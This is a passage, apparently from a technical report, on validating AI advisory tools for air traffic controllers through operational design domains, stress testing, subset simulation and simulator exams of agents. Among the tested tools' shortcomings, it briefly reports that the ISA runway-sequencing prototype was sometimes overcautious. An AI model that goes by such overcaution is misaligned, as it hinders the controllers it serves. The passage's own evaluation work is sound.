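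The runs must also be independent. The 1.97 million rows in the VCAS data are moments from far fewer encounters, and two rows recorded a fraction of a second apart are almost the same test. If the rows came from 1,800 encounters, n would be 1,800, and the limit would be 0.17% instead of 0.00015%.

Stefani and colleagues cite an older model of software testing in which a run reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. A covered cell guarantees only that a run has reached the relevant conditions. For example, the tool might misjudge the other aircraft's height but still recommend the right climb because the error was small. The run would count as a success, and the fault would stay hidden until an encounter in which the same error changed the advice.

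## Generating test scenarios at the boundary and outside it

Engineers need to test outside the ODD to learn whether its boundary is in the right place. If a conflict tool's ODD allows up to 15 aircraft in the sector and engineers never simulate more, they do not know whether the tool starts to fail at 16 or at 30. They also do not know what the controller will see when a 16th aircraft arrives, and the service cannot always keep that aircraft out. ASAM lists good test coverage of the domain and its borders among the aims of OpenODD. *Towards an Operational Design Domain* reports conflict scenarios run inside and outside an initial ODD for an AI assistant to air traffic controllers.

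To find the boundary, engineers must see what the learned component would advise at 16, 17 or 18 aircraft, so they turn off any function that suppresses its advice. They then run the same scenarios with the complete tool to check what the controller receives.

### Five ways to be outside

The conflict tool from the earlier examples has an ODD of up to 15 aircraft, closing speeds from 300 to 900 knots and detection distances from 40 to 100 miles, with at least four minutes before loss of separation. A test can be outside this ODD in five ways:

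- One parameter is past its limit. The sector holds 18 aircraft and everything else is ordinary. If the advice gets worse, the traffic count is probably the reason.
- Every parameter is within its range, but a relation is broken, as it is when two aircraft detected at 40 miles close at 900 knots.
- The ODD does not list the condition. An aircraft loses cabin pressure, and its crew descend through several occupied levels without waiting for a clearance. The traffic count, speeds and distances may all be normal.
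- The input data are missing, late or wrong. The surveillance feed freezes for a minute, in which an aircraft at 460 knots flies almost 8 miles. The real traffic may still be inside the ODD, so the simulator has to keep separate records of the true positions and those the tool receives.
- The situation leaves the ODD in the middle of a run. The run starts with 14 aircraft, the tool recommends a turn, and two more aircraft enter before the controller has acted on it.

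Only the last of these tests shows what happens to advice already on the display. The turn was inside the ODD when the tool recommended it, but one of the new arrivals may now be in the way. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which covers road vehicles that a remote operator can take over, distinguishes three outcomes at an ODD border: the operator takes over as planned, the vehicle fails to detect the border and drives on, or the vehicle detects the border and starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

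An advisory tool has rough equivalents. It could warn ten minutes ahead that the sector will exceed 15 aircraft, carry on as before, or withdraw its recommendation when conditions leave its operational design domain. Testers need scenarios with both slow and sudden exits, because a tool that can warn of a forecast rise in traffic may get no advance notice of a radar failure.

### Conditions that the ODD does not list

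Software can generate most of these tests from the ODD itself. It can raise a value above its maximum, choose a pair of values that breaks a relation, corrupt a listed input, or steer a run across a limit. But it cannot generate the emergency descent if no listed parameter describes emergencies, because every test it produces, inside or outside the ODD, is a set of values for the listed parameters.

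*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter that restricts the search for driving scenarios to the system's intended scope. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that the description of an operating domain depends on human understanding of the expected variations and limitations, and that it shapes data collection, testing and deployment. A condition omitted from the description can therefore be missing from the training data, the tests and the checks on live traffic.

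Incident reports are one source of unlisted conditions. They describe combinations that have occurred, including some that designers would not have imagined. However, they over-represent dramatic events, and reports from before the tool entered service cannot show how controllers behave when they follow its advice.

In a hazard analysis, a team takes each input and function and asks what would happen if it were missing, late or wrong. For the cleared level in the flight data, one resulting scenario might be that a crew has accepted a climb the controller has not yet entered. Controllers can add local knowledge that never reached an incident report, for example that one airline's heavily loaded flights climb more slowly than the software predicts.

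Engineers can turn each of these conditions into a test. If the tool fails the test, the developer can add the condition to the ODD as a parameter, which software can then vary like any other.

Engineers cannot calculate coverage for unlisted conditions, because there are no cells to count. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. If engineers sort N incident reports by type of condition, and n₁ types occur exactly once, the probability that the next report will contain a new type is about n₁/N. With 200 reports and ten types that occur once, this is 5%, so reading more reports is probably worthwhile. The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, so it does not account for new kinds of aircraft or procedures.

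### What counts as a pass

The tool passes a test inside the ODD if it gives acceptable advice in time, and passes one outside if it gives a timely warning or no advice. A warning is timely if the controller still has time to find and issue a resolution unaided. Good advice without a warning fails outside the ODD because the controller cannot tell that the advice is unsupported. Engineers should still record such cases separately, since they are evidence for extending the ODD. When a run leaves the ODD, the criterion changes at the exit, and engineers have to decide beforehand how many seconds the tool has to react.

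The results depend heavily on how engineers score the tool when it gives no advice. For example, they might run 600 tests inside the ODD, each with a conflict that needs advice, and 400 outside it.

| What the controller receives | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable advice, no warning | 540 | 60 |
| Bad advice, no warning | 24 | 20 |
| Timely warning | 0 | 120 |
| Silence | 36 | 200 |

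The next table compares the pass rates of this tool with those of a useless one that never produces any output.

| Scoring rule | This tool: inside | This tool: outside | Silent tool: inside | Silent tool: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence always fails | 90% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Silence passes only outside | 90% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Silence always passes | 96% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The middle rule matches the criteria above only if engineers report results inside and outside the ODD separately. A combined score would be 86% for this tool, and engineers could raise it by adding tests outside the ODD in which the tool reliably stays silent. Unnecessary warnings inside the ODD must also count as failures, or a tool that warned constantly would pass every test.

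Even the middle rule is appropriate only if the controller understands what the tool's silence means. If a blank panel can mean either "no conflict found" or "no advice available", a controller could believe that the traffic is safe in the 200 silent runs outside the ODD. In that case, 30% is the fairer figure. The developer can remove the ambiguity by displaying the two states differently.

### Bisection along one parameter

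Suppose the tool gives acceptable advice up to some traffic count and fails at every higher count, and the first failing count could be any number from 1 to 20. Testing the counts in order could take 19 runs. Bisection tests a value near the middle and discards the half that the result rules out.

If the first failing count is 14, a run with 10 aircraft succeeds, leaving 11 to 20 as candidates, and a run with 15 fails, leaving 11 to 15. Runs with 12 and 13 then succeed and a run with 14 fails, which identifies 14 as the first failing count and shows that the ODD's limit of 15 is too high. Five runs are always enough because five yes-or-no results can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 possibilities.

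A binary search for the boundary works only if every run with the same aircraft count gives the same result. But 14 aircraft can be arranged in countless ways, and the tool may handle some and fail in others. The boundary is then the count at which the failure rate exceeds a tolerable level, such as 5%. If the true rate at the count being tested is 1%, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 170 runs for a 5% risk of error in each direction. Five such steps take 850 runs and still leave about a 23% chance of at least one wrong decision, which would send the rest of the search into the wrong half. Counts nearer the boundary need more runs, about 4,600 if the true failure rate is 4%.

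Bisection also assumes that all the failures are on one side of the boundary. If the tool fails with 7 aircraft because of a quirk in its training data, a search that begins with a success at 10 will never test that case.

To explore two parameters, engineers can repeat the search over one at several values of the other. If the results are deterministic, six runs are enough to locate a boundary between 300 and 900 knots to within 10 knots. If the four-minute relation determines where the tool fails, the boundary will be near 600 knots for conflicts detected at 45 miles, 675 knots at 50 miles and 825 knots at 60 miles. These points lie on a straight line, so three searches, or 18 runs, could suggest a relation that nobody had written down.

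### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a late turn followed by a slow response, and there are far too many sequences to try them all. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a learning program to search for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system on which PYCASX is modelled. The search has four steps:

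1. Engineers choose a starting encounter and a probability model of what can vary. In the two-aircraft tests, this was how pilots fly when they are not following advice, according to a model based on US radar data.
2. At each one-second step, the search program picks a random seed, a number that determines what the simulated pilots do next. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the program can return to any moment and try another continuation without seeing inside the tested software.
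3. The run ends with a near mid-air collision or after 50 steps, and the program calculates a score.
4. The program repeats the process, mostly following branches that have scored well but sometimes trying neglected ones.

Let pₜ be the probability density of the pilots' behaviour at step t, d the distance by which the aircraft miss each other, and R a fixed reward for finding a failure. The score is:

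G = Σ ln pₜ + R, if the run ends in a near mid-air collision

G = Σ ln pₜ − d, if it does not

For example, suppose R is zero and d is measured in feet. A run of fairly ordinary flying that ends in a miss of 2,000 feet, with a sum of logarithms of −20, scores −2,020. A collision that needs much stranger flying, with a sum of −40, scores −40, and a more likely collision, with a sum of −30, scores −30. The program therefore looks for a failure first and then for a more likely one.

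Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random sampling found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the program then steered them towards one. In the other 82, a near collision may have been impossible, or the program may have missed it.

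Several failures arose from the pilots' reaction time, which the simulation set at five seconds for the first advisory. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, so the pilot began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft instead of above it. The VCAS component ODD assumes that pilots react instantly, and a simulation with that assumption could not have produced this failure.

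In three-aircraft encounters, the search found 25 near mid-air collisions in 100 cases. In some, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and flew at the same vertical rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation.

The same program can compare two systems by running them in parallel and searching for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. They found 28 paths, from 10 starting encounters, in which a later ACAS X prototype failed but its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded. They also found 39 paths, from 22 encounters, in which only TCAS failed. The developer of a conflict tool could use this comparison after retraining the model to find where the new version is worse.

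*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how adaptive stress testing spread to flight management systems, automated driving and large language models. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), one failure was a predicted turn that ran about 3 nautical miles past the waypoint where it should have ended. A conflict tool also depends on predicted trajectories, and 3 nautical miles is more than half the usual horizontal separation minimum.

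*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 maritime applications of the method and presents a new one. Its search program controls two ships and looks for course changes that make them collide with a third, which has a collision-avoidance system. The program can change the course of each ship it controls up to five times.

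The search program caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic cases. The team then changed the tested system so that it avoided other ships by turning to port instead of starboard, and the same program caused only 19. After the team trained it further on both versions, the program caused 55. The count had fallen to 19 because the program had learned to exploit turns to starboard, so the drop did not show an improvement in safety. Engineers who update a conflict tool therefore need to retrain the search program before they compare failure counts. Retraining can be slow, as each full training run in the ship study took more than five days on average.

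Adaptive stress testing does not account for an ODD by default. Engineers can restrict the search to the ODD, or let it cross the ODD's limits and record which ones it crossed before each failure.

### Subset simulation

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing does the first two. Subset simulation is a method for estimating the probability when failures are too rare for random sampling. It divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Let F₁ to Fₘ be regions of the parameter space, each inside the one before, with Fₘ the region of actual failure. As *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (2020) explains, the failure probability is then a product:

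p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

For a conflict tool, failure could mean that two aircraft pass within 5 miles even though the controller followed the advice. The procedure might run as follows:

1. Engineers draw 1,000 scenarios from a model of ordinary traffic, run them and record the closest approach in each.
2. They find the distance that separates the closest 10% from the rest, for example 20 miles.
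3. They make small random changes to those 100 scenarios to produce 900 more. They accept changes according to how likely the traffic model makes the new scenario, and only if the aircraft still pass within 20 miles.
4. They find the closest 10% of the new set, which might pass within 15 miles, and repeat the process until at least 10% of a set pass within 5 miles.

If this takes six levels, each with a probability of 10%, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The engineers have used 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs, whereas with random sampling they would need ten million runs to expect ten failures. The estimate is still uncertain, partly because scenarios derived from the same ancestor resemble each other.

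*Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applies the method to aircraft. In one illustration, none of the first 100 random samples reaches the target region, but samples at later levels get progressively closer until some do. Industry now uses the method for automated driving. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already used similar techniques but named scenario spaces with many dimensions as a key limitation. A sector with 15 aircraft has at least 75 parameters if each aircraft has two horizontal coordinates, a level, a speed and a heading.

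Subset simulation also needs a measure that changes gradually as failure approaches. Suppose a frozen surveillance feed reduces separation from 12 miles to 3, with no intermediate values. The procedure would keep refining ordinary close encounters and might never sample the frozen feed, so its estimate of the failure probability would be too low.

### Failures that may be too improbable to matter

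A search designed to find failures may find only ones that will almost never happen. Lee and colleagues accept that many of the failures they found would be very rare in operation. In one, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended unusually fast. They also note that the designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then give more alerts. The ship study is even more open to the objection that its failures are unlikely to happen, because its scoring rewards the other ships for steering towards an interception.

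One method is to weight each failure by the probability of the conditions that cause it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) does this for a neural network that detects runways in camera images. The search covers approach angles from 1 to 7 degrees, but the operational model gives them a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 14% of approaches are between 3.5 and 4 degrees and only about one in a billion is steeper than 6 degrees. A missed runway at 6.5 degrees therefore adds almost nothing to the estimated failure probability.

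The accuracy of the weights depends on the model they come from. Lee and colleagues think their model overstates the likelihood of sudden manoeuvres because it leaves out the traffic alerts that pilots receive beforehand.

A model can also err dangerously by underestimating how likely a combination of events is. Suppose each of four aircraft leaves its planned route in 1% of hours. If these deviations are independent, all four will occur in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But suppose they happen only during storms, which occur in 2% of hours and give each aircraft an independent 50% chance of deviating. All four will then deviate in the same hour with probability 0.02 × 0.5⁴, or once in 800 hours. Each aircraft deviates as often as before, but the combination is 125,000 times more likely. Before dismissing a failure as too improbable, engineers should therefore check whether the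 events behind it share a cause.

An improbable failure can also expose a fault worth correcting. The conflicting messages in the three-aircraft encounters were very rare, but they came from a coordination method that handles aircraft in pairs. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it. If a search found that a conflict tool ignores the third aircraft whenever two others have the same callsign prefix, the developer should correct the software even if that encounter would occur only once in a century, because the same fault could affect much more ordinary traffic.

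## What simulation has shown in air traffic control

In *Towards an Operational Design Domain for Safe Human-AI Teaming* (2024), Stefani, Jameel and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) defined an initial ODD for a digital partner that supports air traffic controllers in tasks such as detecting and resolving conflicts. They generated conflict scenarios from the written description of the ODD, simulated them inside and outside the ODD, and used the results to discuss whether ODDs are feasible in air traffic control.

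Only DLR staff can open the full paper in its repository. The public abstract does not list the ODD's parameters, name the tools or report how often the partner failed on either side of the boundary. The abstract is evidence that engineers can apply the method to a controller's work, but it cannot help them decide where such a tool's limits should be.

### DLR's digital controller

The study was part of LOKI, a four-year DLR project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. The project's digital controller takes charge of whole flights and issues instructions without waiting for a human to confirm them. *Synergies in the Skies* (2025), another LOKI paper, places it at EASA's Level 2B for this reason. DLR divides the work by flight so that human controllers keep practising every part of the job. If the software handled all the conflicts, the human controller could lose track of them.

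According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), in simulations human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and that they handled this load safely and efficiently. Neither gives the number of runs or how DLR measured safety.

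The figure describes the team, so it does not establish a limit for the digital controller. Suppose a sector's declared capacity is 40 aircraft an hour and 50 arrive. If the human controls 30 of them and the digital controller 20, neither has exceeded the 40 that one controller may handle today. The number of aircraft is also only a rough measure of difficulty. *Synergies in the Skies* points out that a busy sector may still be simple if the flights are well separated and follow each other along fixed routes.

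The extra traffic becomes a problem if the digital controller has to hand flights back to the human controller. *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026) compares ways of doing this, using prototype displays and an expert workshop, and recommends returning both aircraft in a conflict at the same time. In the example, a complete failure would leave one person with 50 aircraft an hour in a sector meant for 40. Neither of DLR's accounts mentions a run in which the digital controller failed at that load, although such a run would show whether the higher capacity is usable.

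### Building and checking a digital twin

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air navigation provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has published much more detail. Its simulator, BluebirdDT, is the probabilistic digital twin of London's en-route airspace mentioned earlier. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulator works and what evidence would justify relying on it.

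In replay mode, the twin reproduces recorded flights. Radar positions arrive every 6 seconds, during which an aircraft at 460 knots flies about three quarters of a nautical mile, so the replay is approximate. Replay also cannot test a tool's advice, because recorded aircraft follow their original paths whatever the tool recommends.

To test advice, the twin has to predict where each aircraft will go. It calculates this from the aircraft's last known position, its flight plan and the clearances it has received. Users can choose between several prediction methods, including BADA, a standard model of aircraft performance, and a machine-learning model. The machine-learning model produces a range of possible trajectories because nobody on the ground knows exactly how fast a particular flight will climb.

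Keane and colleagues distinguish the twin's accuracy, which is how closely its output matches recorded data, from its fidelity, which is how realistically it represents the airspace. Fidelity includes whether anything relevant is missing. A twin could predict every airliner's position to within 100 metres and still have poor fidelity because it left out a military jet that was forcing the airliners to turn.

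A probabilistic twin also needs the right amount of uncertainty. Suppose its predicted range of climb rates should contain 90% of real climbs but contains only 70%. Simulated traffic would then be more predictable than real traffic, and a conflict tool would perform better in tests than in service.

The team is organising its evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that supports one main claim with smaller claims, evidence and stated assumptions. The main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown this. They present the framework as an outline of the evidence they still have to produce, and they leave safety out of the framework because the twin is currently intended for research and development.

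### AI agents take a trainee controller's exam

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used the twin to give AI agents a version of the exam that NATS gives its trainees. Trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then sit exam exercises they have not seen before. The team recreated both sets of exercises in BluebirdDT and kept the exam exercises hidden from the agents.

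In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped decide which of the course's objectives should apply to a machine. The exam covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not radio technique or human factors. The agents send instructions through a software interface, and the levels at which aircraft must leave the sector are fixed in advance. Engineers can switch off the simulated wind if an agent cannot deal with it. These inclusions and exclusions serve much the same purpose as an operational domain, although Carvell and colleagues do not use that term. They assessed the agents only within these limits.

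The two agents were prototypes called Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels, then uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust the plans until they are safe and efficient. Both agents themselves issue instructions to aircraft, and Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3. As described, neither has a component trained on data, so their results are little evidence of how a learned component behaves when traffic differs from its training data.

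Before trusting the exam, the team had to check that the conflicts in the original exercises also occurred in BluebirdDT. They took the instructions that trainees had given in the college's simulator, entered them into BluebirdDT and compared the resulting flight paths.

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within the error limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
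| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 miles | 10 ft |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 miles | 32 ft |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 miles | 37 ft |

The limits were 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half of each separation minimum. Instructors suggested them, judging that errors of that size were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. They are loose for a pair of aircraft, since two errors of 2.5 miles in opposite directions add up to the 5-mile minimum. But the mean errors are about a tenth of the horizontal limit or less, and the team checked by hand every aircraft that exceeded a limit. The comparison shows that one simulator reproduces another, and does not show whether either reproduces real aircraft.

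Each agent then controlled three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each run and graded each competency on a four-point scale, with written reasons. A certified assessor considered the three reports together and gave the final grades. The team revised Hawk after the first round and tested it again seven months later.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
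|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency, so neither agent passed. Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Hawk missed exit levels three times in January, once by enough to involve two sectors above. Its developers then gave exit levels a higher priority and made Hawk look for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level.

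### Why agents failed on safety without losing separation

The assessor found no loss of separation by Falcon in any exercise, and Hawk had none either. But the assessor recorded that Hawk issued one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times, and that Falcon did not ensure safety in several situations.

Trainees learn to give fail-safe instructions, which keep aircraft separated even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A controller could clear it all the way up and plan to turn the other aircraft in two minutes. But if the radio fails or another pilot is talking, the second instruction may come too late and the two aircraft may collide. The fail-safe instruction is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed.

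Both agents would have passed a test that counts only losses of separation, but on very little evidence. After three runs without a loss, an agent could still lose separation in up to 63% of such runs, at 95% confidence. The instructors learned much more from the same 90 minutes because they judged every instruction by what could have happened next.

Their judgement needs its own check, so Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Agreement on how the runs ranked was moderate to good, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement on either measure. The two figures are almost the same piece of evidence. With m instructors, the mean correlation follows from W:

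ρ = (m · W − 1) / (m − 1)

For seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives a correlation of 0.58. Such correlations also ignore whether one instructor is stricter than another, which matters in a pass-or-fail exam. The team also calculated a form of the intraclass correlation that accounts for strictness, and reports similar results. The instructors agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees.

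Hawk's improvement is harder to interpret. The team describes only three exam exercises, so both rounds seem to have used the same ones. They were hidden from the agent, but its developers had read detailed comments on what went wrong in them. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those 90 minutes of traffic, and a test on new exercises would show how much.

### What carries over to a tool that only advises

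Hawk and Falcon carry out their own plans, whereas a Level 1 tool depends on a controller, who may accept the first step of a plan and reject the second. The fail-safe standard is therefore at least as important for advice. If a conflict tool recommends the full climb because its plan includes a turn two minutes later, the controller may accept the climb without knowing that it is safe only if the turn follows.

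Engineers can turn this standard into an automatic test. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a control agent that repeatedly simulates two futures. In one, all aircraft follow their current plans. In the other, radio contact is lost with every aircraft, and they continue along their routes. Mallard treats a breach of separation in either future as a conflict. It resolves the earliest conflict, then simulates the traffic again because the change may have removed a later conflict or created a new one. For an advisory tool, testers could simulate the controller accepting one recommendation and ignoring all the rest. This would catch the unsafe climb, but it would not cover every uncertainty that instructors consider, such as a slow pilot response.

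Advice also has to make sense to the person who receives it. Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly techniques that trainees learn. A controller would have to work out why such a path is safe before accepting it, perhaps in little time. *Collaborative Air Traffic Control* (Gerdes, Wüstenbecker and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop in which eight controllers preferred resolutions like those a human would choose. A tool's performance region may therefore be smaller for advice than for direct control, because a controller may not understand a sound resolution in time to use it.

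No controllers received advice in the Bluebird exam, so it cannot show whether they would notice bad advice. One SESAR trial is closer to how an advisory tool would be used. According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, eight en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated simulated traffic over three days. They worked with a conflict-detection tool alone, with the tool plus recommendations from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with the tool plus recommendations based on expert judgement. This design can separate the effect of receiving any advice from the effect of receiving it from an AI. SESAR considered it too early to give even provisional results.

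### A sequencing aid in a simulated tower

NLR, a Dutch aerospace centre, has helped to assess the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype whose users did receive its advice. ISA is designed for tower controllers at Alicante airport in Spain and suggests the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the runway. It treats the airport as having a single runway. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) use ISA to demonstrate an assessment method that begins long before a tool is finished.

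ISA's learned component predicts how many seconds remain until an arriving aircraft lands. It was trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic containing roughly 10,000 landings. A conventional optimisation program then calculates the sequence from these predictions, taxi times and other data. If the sequence changes, the affected entries blink on the controller's display for ten seconds. The new order stays on the display unless the controller acts against it, for example by clearing a different aircraft for take-off. Stroeve and colleagues place ISA at Level 2A, but the controller still issues every clearance, so the findings are relevant to advisory tools.

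Before the main simulation, the developers discussed roles with controllers, showed them static displays and held a one-day hazard analysis with seven people. These activities and the preparation for the simulations helped identify conditions that could affect runway operations. They include a distracted controller, a blocked radio channel, a change of shift, a sudden failure of ISA, and winds or aircraft types absent from the training data. Each could become an ODD parameter or a test scenario.

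The team combined some of these conditions into critical scenarios. In one, an arriving aircraft is first in the sequence, and ISA moves a departure ahead of it because there seems to be enough time. The controller is looking at something near the runway and misses the change. After some confusion, the controller follows the new sequence and clears the departure late, and the arriving crew has to break off its landing.

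Two errors that are tolerable separately can be unsafe together. Suppose, for illustration, that ISA predicts a landing in 120 seconds and the departure needs 90 seconds to take off and leave the runway clear. If the controller is 20 seconds late, the runway is clear after 110 seconds, still before the landing. If ISA's prediction is 20 seconds too long, the aircraft lands after 100 seconds, when the runway is already clear. With both errors, the aircraft lands 10 seconds before the runway is clear. In this example, the ODD therefore needs to keep the sum of the prediction error and the controller's delay below 30 seconds. Engineers testing the learned component alone would have no reason to look for this limit.

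In another scenario, ISA moves an arrival ahead of a departure and the controller disagrees. Clearing the departure anyway may force the arriving aircraft to abandon its landing if the prediction is right, but avoids a needless delay if it is wrong. Testers should therefore not count every rejected recommendation as a human error or every accepted one as a success.

The developers then ran eight sessions with controllers in a full tower simulator, which showed how the controllers worked with the display. The controllers found ISA useful as an extra safety net and its explanations clear, but some explanations came too late, and ISA was sometimes overcautious. Preparing, running and analysing the simulation took about 90 days and eight people, compared with one day and seven people for the hazard analysis. The quicker methods were useful for finding conditions worth testing.

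The sessions left open whether controllers would detect a wrong sequence, so Stroeve and colleagues recommend including wrong sequences in future simulations. They also want to test the arrival predictions on data from real operations, and they suggest showing controllers how certain ISA's advice is. ISA has not entered service, and the researchers do not consider it ready for testing in a live tower.

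### Tests before the tool exists

Developers can learn about some of the human conditions before they have working software. In a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden person plays the AI and controls what appears on the user's screen. The University of York's *Wizard of Oz prototyping for automated decision-making tools in air traffic control* describes WIZARD, a project with NATS to find out whether this technique suits air traffic tools. Full simulations need specialised rooms, equipment and qualified staff, so a cheaper method would let developers test ideas earlier.

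The WIZARD team has interviewed controllers about how they work and turned the findings into requirements for an interactive prototype. It has also used workshops to explore when controllers might use the tool and how they might respond. The team next plans to collect reactions to paper and digital prototypes and to test the prototype with controllers in a laboratory at York. It has not yet published results from those tests, so the method is plausible but has little evidence behind it. HAIKU, the research project that developed ISA, also used the method for a planned coordinator of drones and air taxis, for which no AI existed.

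Such a test could help to check the conflict tool's four-minute relation. A person could choose the recommendations while a team measures how long controllers take to act on them in difficult traffic. The developers could then correct the relation before training a model.

The method cannot locate the performance region, because the advice comes from a person, who makes different mistakes from a trained model. A skilled controller behind the screen would probably never recommend a turn for the wrong aircraft. The team could script such an error, but only after someone had thought of it. A person may also be too slow to imitate a tool that updates its advice every few seconds for 15 aircraft.

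### The simulator has its own domain

A simulation is valid only under certain conditions, which limits what it can show about a tool's ODD. The digital twin BluebirdDT represents London's en-route airspace from 19,500 to 66,000 feet in detail but includes the busier airspace below it only in simplified form. It covers civil flights and takes account of military and police aircraft only where they affect civil traffic. If a conflict tool's ODD extended down to 10,000 feet, a successful test in BluebirdDT would provide little evidence of how the tool performs below 19,500 feet.

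Even within those limits, small errors can change a result near a threshold. If the twin misplaces two aircraft by a quarter of a mile each, in opposite directions, the distance between them is wrong by half a mile. A simulated closest approach of 5.3 miles could then be an actual 4.8 miles, so the result should count as undecided. An error of this size would not move the results for PRE0405 (3.3 miles) or REK0365 (6.7 miles) across the threshold.

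The problem is likely to be worse outside the ODD, because engineers check simulated trajectories against recorded ones, which mostly come from ordinary operations. Tests meant to find the tool's limits may therefore depend on the least certain part of the simulator.

Tests in simulation can also miss errors that come from training on simulated data. ISA's arrival model was trained on simulated landings, and controllers then tried ISA in a simulated tower. If simulated aircraft slow down on approach more regularly than real ones, in both the training data and the test, the predictions will look good and further sessions will not expose the error. Following Stroeve and colleagues' recommendation to use real data is therefore more important than running the same simulation again.

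Scripted traffic has a different weakness, because it is limited to what its writers expected. *AIRHILT* (2025) presents a test platform for conflict detection with six families of scenarios, including misheard runway clearances, vehicles and animals on runways, aircraft closing on each other in flight, and intruders that do not broadcast their position. The current version deliberately excludes mechanical failures, so a tool could succeed in all six families without being tested on an aircraft that cannot hold its altitude. BluebirdDT can generate scenarios from prompts to a large language model, which may add variety, but the person writing the prompt still largely decides what kinds of problems to request.

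### What a failure outside the ODD means

Suppose engineers run a conflict tool in traffic outside its ODD, with its warnings switched off, and it gives bad advice in 30% of the runs. The boundary may be in the right place, but the tool might also fail as often inside the ODD, or the scenarios might have no good solution. Engineers can distinguish these explanations by running comparable scenarios inside the ODD and by asking skilled controllers to handle the scenarios outside it unaided. The failure rates below are illustrative.

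| Tool inside | Tool outside | Controllers outside | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 1% | Conditions outside the boundary defeat the tool |
| 28% | 30% | 1% | The tool is weak everywhere |
| 1% | 30% | 29% | The scenarios are too hard for anyone |

Only the first row supports the boundary, and it does not show which condition caused the failures. To find the cause, engineers need pairs of runs that differ in one respect. If the tool fails with 16 aircraft, they can remove one that has no part in the conflict and rerun the same traffic with 15. If the tool succeeds with 15 in many such pairs, the limit on the traffic count is probably justified. If it still fails with 15, the extra aircraft was not the cause, and the tool has a fault inside its ODD.

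## The operator as part of the operating conditions

A wrong recommendation does no harm if the controller notices the mistake and issues a better instruction in time. Whether that happens depends on the controller as well as the traffic. An ODD that lists only traffic, weather and equipment therefore leaves out part of what determines whether the tool is safe.

### Why the safe conditions depend on the operator

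The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

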